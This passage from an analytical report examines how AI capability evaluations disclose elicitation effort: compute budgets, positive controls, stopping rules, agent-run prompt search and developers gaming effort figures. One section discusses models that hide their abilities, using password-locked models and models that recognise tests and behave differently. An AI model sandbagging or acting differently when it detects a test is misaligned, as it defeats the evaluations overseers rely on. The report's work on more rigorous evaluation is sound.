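| Access | Required | Absent | Encouraged | Required | Encouraged |
| Expertise | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Discarded attempts | Encouraged | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent |
| Stopping rule | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Absent |
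| Evidence that more effort would add little | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Absent |

None of the five proposed standards requires evaluators to publish how many set-ups they tried, what happened to the ones they discarded, why they stopped, or evidence that more work would have added little. Audit Cards cover inputs in the most detail but don't cover what the auditors tried. METR's guidelines set a stopping rule for the work and ideally have a second team try to beat the score, but they don't call for disclosure of hours, compute or qualifications.

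Two entries involve some judgement. METR's stopping rule counts only as encouraged because evaluators must follow it but don't have to report how the work ended. STREAM's required forecast of future performance doesn't count as evidence here because it doesn't have to be based on an experiment.

### Equal budgets and best efforts

ARC Prize's two harnesses measured different things about GPT-6 Astra, and evaluators face the same choice in other comparisons between models. They can give every model the same budget and set-up to see which does more with them, or use whatever prompts and tools suit each model to see what each can do.

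*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a same-budget comparison at AISI. The team ran three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one scaffold and the same prompts. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. The team allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, or roughly ten to a thousand times the usual limit. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt.

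To make the budgets equal, McFadyen and colleagues first had to work out what a typical budget was. Other evaluators had published their limits in different units, such as output tokens, turns or minutes, which McFadyen and colleagues had to convert. For two benchmarks they estimated the figure from their own runs. They ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" reasoning effort and OpenAI's at "high". They capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call for both, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the models had done the same amount of reasoning.

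A same-budget comparison therefore needs a precise definition of the budget and a description of the feedback models received. Without these, two evaluators could both report "10 million tokens" and still have given their models very different opportunities. In this study, the budget covered input, output and reasoning tokens, but not the tokens used by a separate model that marked some of the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, knowing whether an answer was right helped models make better use of further attempts.

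Hours spent on elicitation matter much less here, since nobody is trying to elicit each model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, and they warn that using the same set-up for every model doesn't guarantee full elicitation.

The two comparisons need different disclosures:

| Disclosure | Same budget | Best effort for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The limit, its unit and what counts towards it | Compute used in the search and the final run; scores at several budgets |
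| Prompts, tools and scaffold | Any difference between models | The full set-up for each model |
| Time and expertise | Who built the shared set-up, and which models they built it with | Hours and skills for each model |
| Iterations and discarded attempts | Needed if anyone tuned the shared set-up | Needed for each model |
| Access | Version and safeguards for each model | The same, plus anything the developer refused |
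| Stopping rule | The budget serves as the rule | The rule, and why work on each model ended |
| Evidence that more effort would add little | Not needed to compare scores at that budget | Needed for each model |

The set-up details that existing checklists cover are often enough for a same-budget comparison. Best-effort comparisons matter more for judging danger, and they depend heavily on items that the proposals leave out.

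### Why equal inputs don't make scores comparable

The usual argument for disclosing effort is that it lets readers compare scores fairly. If two developers each report 300 hours, 50 set-ups and a budget of 10 million tokens, readers can rule out some explanations for a difference in their results, such as one team having worked ten times as long as the other.

But readers can attribute the rest of the difference to the models only if equal inputs buy equal elicitation, and often they don't. One team may be more skilled, or may happen to start with a scaffold that suits its model. The models may also respond differently to the same resources, as in this invented example:

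| Token budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 1 million | 30% | 32% |
| 10 million | 31% | 45% |

If both developers stop at 1 million tokens, the models look alike. On a test of 100 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if both reports fully disclosed the budget, readers could not tell that B can solve many more tasks than A with a larger one.

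Publishing the scores at 0.1 and 1 million tokens would help a little. A gained 10 points between those budgets and B gained 12, so a careful reader would treat both final scores as lower bounds. The models separate only at 10 million tokens, where A has almost stopped improving while B gained another 13 points and may well have more to gain. But a gap of 14 points is only about two standard errors on 100 tasks, so the developers should repeat the runs before relying on it.

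A's flat curve shows only what extra tokens would add with the current set-up, so it doesn't prove that 31 percent is A's limit either. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations can make a curve level off. For example, A's scaffold might delete early notes, in which case extra tokens would help little until someone fixed the scaffold.

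Real models differ in much the same way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. It measures progress on narrow cyber tasks by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, that length rose from about two hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 to 50 million tokens per task. The estimated trend over the past year's models was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Evaluators who kept the budget at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the rate of progress, even though they tested old and new models under identical conditions.

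Both AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend reporting performance as a curve over compute. This is probably the most useful addition to existing checklists, because it shows how performance changed with compute as well as how much compute the testers used. A similar curve would be useful for human effort. A developer could plot its best score on the tuning questions after 10, 50, 100 and 300 hours of work, then report one final score on questions it had held out. Readers would learn much more from seeing that the score was still rising at 300 hours than from the total number of hours alone.

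### Positive controls

Another way to judge elicitation is to try the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence from a negative result. The paper is mainly about attempts to make models produce harmful outputs, but the calculation also works for capabilities. It uses q₁, the probability that the procedure reveals the capability in a model that has it, and q₀, the probability of a false alarm in a model that lacks it. A false alarm might happen because a grader makes a mistake or an expert gives away the answer in a hint.

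A model with the capability produces a negative result with probability 1 − q₁, and a model without it does so with probability 1 − q₀. A negative result therefore favours absence by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). The last column of the table assumes the evaluators initially thought the capability was equally likely to be present or absent.

| q₁ | q₀ | Factor in favour of absence | Remaining chance that the capability is present |
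|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 40% |

With q₁ at 0.9 and no false alarms, a negative result is strong evidence that the capability is absent. With q₁ at 0.3 it is very weak evidence, since the procedure would miss the capability seven times in ten. The last row has a high q₁ but is almost as uninformative, because the procedure nearly always gives a positive result whether or not the capability is there. A company that discloses only how often its red team succeeds leaves out the false-alarm rate, which readers also need.

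Readers can't infer q₁, the probability that a procedure finds a capability the model has, from hours alone. Suppose two teams each spend 300 hours on a new model and find nothing. One team's procedure has a q₁ of 0.9 and the other's has a q₁ of 0.3, perhaps because its scaffold crashes on long tasks. The first result favours absence by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 1.4. Another 300 hours with the faulty scaffold might not raise q₁ at all. More time probably helps on average, but a reader can't estimate q₁ from hours without seeing how the procedure performs on something it ought to find.

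The number of attempts can mislead in a similar way. If an expert sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the last reply, Kaur would count them as one trial because the prompts aren't independent. The same reasoning applies to a team that tries forty scaffolds in a single search. A second trial would require someone else to start again without seeing the first team's work. Five independent searches with a q₁ of 0.3 would together favour absence by a factor of about 6 (1/0.7⁵) if none of them found the capability. In practice, the teams would probably have read the same papers and tried many of the same tricks, so the real factor would be lower.

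Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. A developer also needs several runs to estimate this success rate, q₁. If a procedure reveals the capability in nine runs out of ten, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.56 to almost 1. At the lower end, a negative result is only about twice as likely when the capability is absent as when it is present. Few evaluators will complete even ten runs if each one is a month-long search.

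Evaluators should also name the control model so that readers can judge whether it resembles the model under test. A very strong control might show its ability even under a clumsy procedure, and the resulting q₁ would be too high for a model that only just has the capability. A control with a modest level of the skill is a harder and more useful test.

Neither kind of control works well for a model that hides its ability. METR suggested an additional check, though not as a firm requirement, using a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless given a password. Evaluators run the whole procedure without the password and see whether they can still recover the full score. Passing would be encouraging, but a model that had learned by itself to recognise tests might hide its ability in some other way. Kaur warns that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test,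 the rate measured on the control will make a negative result seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Kaur's reporting template includes q₁, q₀, the name of the control and the unit that counts as one trial. It would fill one of the largest gaps in the five proposals. Kaur presents the template as mostly reporting figures that developers already have, which seems optimistic for q₁. Many developers could get the number of prompts from their logs, but they would have to run new tests to measure q₁, how often an expert's search succeeds.

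### Stopping rules

Positive controls show how well a procedure works, but evaluators also need to decide when to stop searching. A team might stop because nothing it tries helps any more, because it has used its planned hours, or because the developer withdraws access. The reason affects how to interpret the score, but evaluators seldom have to disclose it.

METR's guidelines contain the clearest rule for when to stop elicitation. Evaluators fix what failures they can on the development tasks, and repeat until no spurious failures remain. They must also have dealt with either every major kind of failure, or the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing. The second option is a practical compromise, because a team may stop even though further work might well raise the score. Readers should know which condition the team met, because dealing with every major kind of failure is much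 better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than fixing five and finding others.

Statisticians have developed many stopping rules for AI evaluations, but most of them determine when to stop collecting samples, not when to stop looking for a better prompt. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists rules that end a test when the confidence interval is narrow enough, when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when extra samples add too little precision. These rules keep evaluators from paying for more questions than they need. However, an evaluator could still measure a bad set-up's score to within half a point without learning what a good one would achieve.

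Evaluators can still use a precaution from *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which makes it harder to stop early on a weak model in a worked example. The method multiplies the width of the model's confidence intervals by a factor, five by default, before checking whether they are narrow enough. It does this because a run of failures doesn't rule out rare successes, which may be what the evaluator wants to find. Similarly, when evaluators are searching for a better set-up, ten failed scaffolds are a poor reason to stop if an attacker needs only one that works.

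A rule for when to stop elicitation has to account for noise. Suppose a team stops after five changes in a row have each added less than three points, or about two questions, to the score on 72 tuning questions. Luck could hide a real improvement and end the search too soon, or make a useless change look good and prolong it. The team could use more questions, repeat each run, or look for a larger gain over several changes combined.

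AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for token use by checking whether a model can solve harder tasks with more compute. This would give evaluators a reason for choosing a particular budget. The budget needed varies by subject. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget, so a budget ten times larger would have been largely wasted. On its cyber tasks, some successes appeared only at 50 million tokens.

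A useful disclosure would state the stopping rule, whether the team chose it before starting, and what ended the work. For instance, a team could report that it had planned to continue until five changes failed, but lost access after two, while the score was still rising. A reader would then know not to treat the score as the model's limit.

### Work that no field captures

A developer could fill in every field in the five proposals and still leave some kinds of elicitation effort undisclosed. The table gives invented examples of entries that would disclose them.

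| Missing disclosure | Entry that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Work inherited from earlier scaffolds | "We spent 40 hours adapting version 6 of our coding scaffold, which four engineers have developed for two years using our own models." |
| Effort on comparison models | "We tried 35 set-ups with our model and two with each competitor's." |
| Work by AI agents | "A person spent three hours supervising an agent, which tried 2,400 prompts using 900 million tokens." |
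| Success on a positive control | "The same procedure revealed the capability in seven of eight runs on an older model known to have it." |
| Reason for stopping | "We stopped when our access ended. The last two changes had each raised the score." |

Inherited work is hard to count. Goemans (2026) distinguishes improvements in a base model from gains from using more compute at test time or building better systems around the model. A test that takes an afternoon can use a scaffold that reflects years of such gains. The developer in the table's first row could truthfully report 40 hours, while an outside evaluator who built a scaffold from scratch might report 400 and still get a lower score. The developer's result would then have much more effort behind it, despite the smaller reported figure.

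Naming the scaffold and its version is more practical than adding up all the earlier hours of work, which would be pointless because every scaffold also depends on other people's ideas and software. If the scaffold is open source, a reader can use the name and version to look up most of its history. For a private scaffold, developers should say roughly how long they have worked on it and which models they used while doing so. The choice of models matters because a scaffold developed with one company's models may suit them better than a rival's. A same-budget test with that scaffold would then favour the first company's models while appearing fair.

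Developers can also deliberately distort comparisons through unequal effort. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have tested many versions of their own model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared a new model with outdated scores from competitors. These cases concerned general capability, where a developer wants its own model to look strong. In a safety report the incentive may reverse, because a developer that wants to show its model adds little danger beyond what is already available would benefit from eliciting its own model weakly and older models well.

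Existing proposals largely treat each model's results separately, so they don't show when one model in a comparison received more elicitation effort than another. Developers can fix this by reporting the effort behind every score in a comparison, including older scores copied from other documents, along with the dates of those older scores. A developer that didn't try to improve a competitor's result can say so briefly. Readers could then discount a large gap between a model that had weeks of elicitation work and one that had none.

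AI agents make human hours a poor measure of search effort. The International Network already lets evaluators use a language model to improve prompts. An evaluator who leaves an agent running overnight might try thousands of prompts with only a few hours of human labour. A reader comparing that report with one that lists 200 hours and 40 prompts could wrongly conclude that the second team searched harder.

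Reporting only the 2,400 prompts would mislead readers in the other direction, because most might be minor rewordings. Luck also inflates the best score from thousands of prompts more than the best score from 12, unless the evaluators set some questions aside. Readers would need to know which agent did the work, what instructions and tools it had, how many tokens it used, how much a person helped, and whether the agent had its own safeguards. An agent that refused to help with dangerous biology would be poor at eliciting capabilities on a biology test, even if the model under test had no safeguards.

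Staff qualifications are hard to apply to an agent, which has no degrees or work history. A positive control works equally well for people, agents and mixed teams. If an agent reliably elicits a known capability in one model, readers have some reason to take its failure with another model seriously. q₁ is therefore more likely than staff hours to remain useful as evaluators automate more of their work.

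### Gaming and cost

Once regulators or journalists compare effort figures, developers will have a reason to raise the figures without improving the elicitation. A company could assign junior staff to a hopeless approach for a month and report the hours, or run a wasteful scaffold to increase the token count. Setting a minimum of, say, 500 hours would encourage this. It would also make a skilled team that found the model's limit in 100 hours look worse than a weak team that took 500.

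The risk that evaluators will inflate their reported hours or attempts is a good reason not to set targets for them, but a weak reason to keep the figures private. Readers can still take a low figure as a sign that the search was brief, because evaluators have little reason to understate their effort. High figures deserve less trust, and readers should look for results that are harder to fake, such as a score on unseen questions or an outside team's failure to improve that score.

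A developer could game those results too, by choosing an easy positive control or tuning its procedure to that control until q₁ looked excellent. An outside evaluator could prevent this by choosing the control and keeping it secret until the procedure was final. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators may exclude or repeat faulty runs, but if doing so lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Likewise, a developer that switched to a new scaffold and published a lower score should have to explain why it didn't use the old one.

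*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require companies to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Hours and set-ups would then be evidence for that assumption, and a large number of hours wouldn't be enough by itself. The paper also proposes stopping development if the justification is inadequate, but concedes that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Taken literally, the rule could halt a great deal of work, and companies would be under heavy pressure to make weak evidence sound convincing. Requiring companies to state and justify their assumptions seems worthwhile even without such a severe penalty.

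The other common objection is the time and labour required, but these go into the elicitation itself, and disclosing it adds very little. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could hopefully carry out the elicitation it recommends within a month. It adds that finding and correcting failures during the test may take a lot of labour.

One set of runs can be enough to draw a curve of tasks solved against token budget. If an evaluator runs each task with a limit of 10 million tokens and logs when the model solves it, the evaluator can also count the tasks solved within 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Separate runs at the smaller limits are needed only if the model is told its budget and plans around it. The largest budget takes the most compute, up to a billion tokens for one attempt at each of 100 tasks. AISI finds that the compute an agent needs rises with the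 length of the task, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to billions for a week. Small evaluators won't be able to draw complete curves for the longest tasks, and AISI is looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

Positive controls and second teams take even more work, since someone has to repeat much of the search. Requiring them for every coding benchmark, or for a dangerous capability that the model has already demonstrated, would be excessive. They are easiest to justify when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe to release with weaker safeguards. A developer without the resources for them could still publish the score, along with the hours it spent, the attempts it discarded and its reason for stopping, and claim only that its own team failed to bring out the capability.
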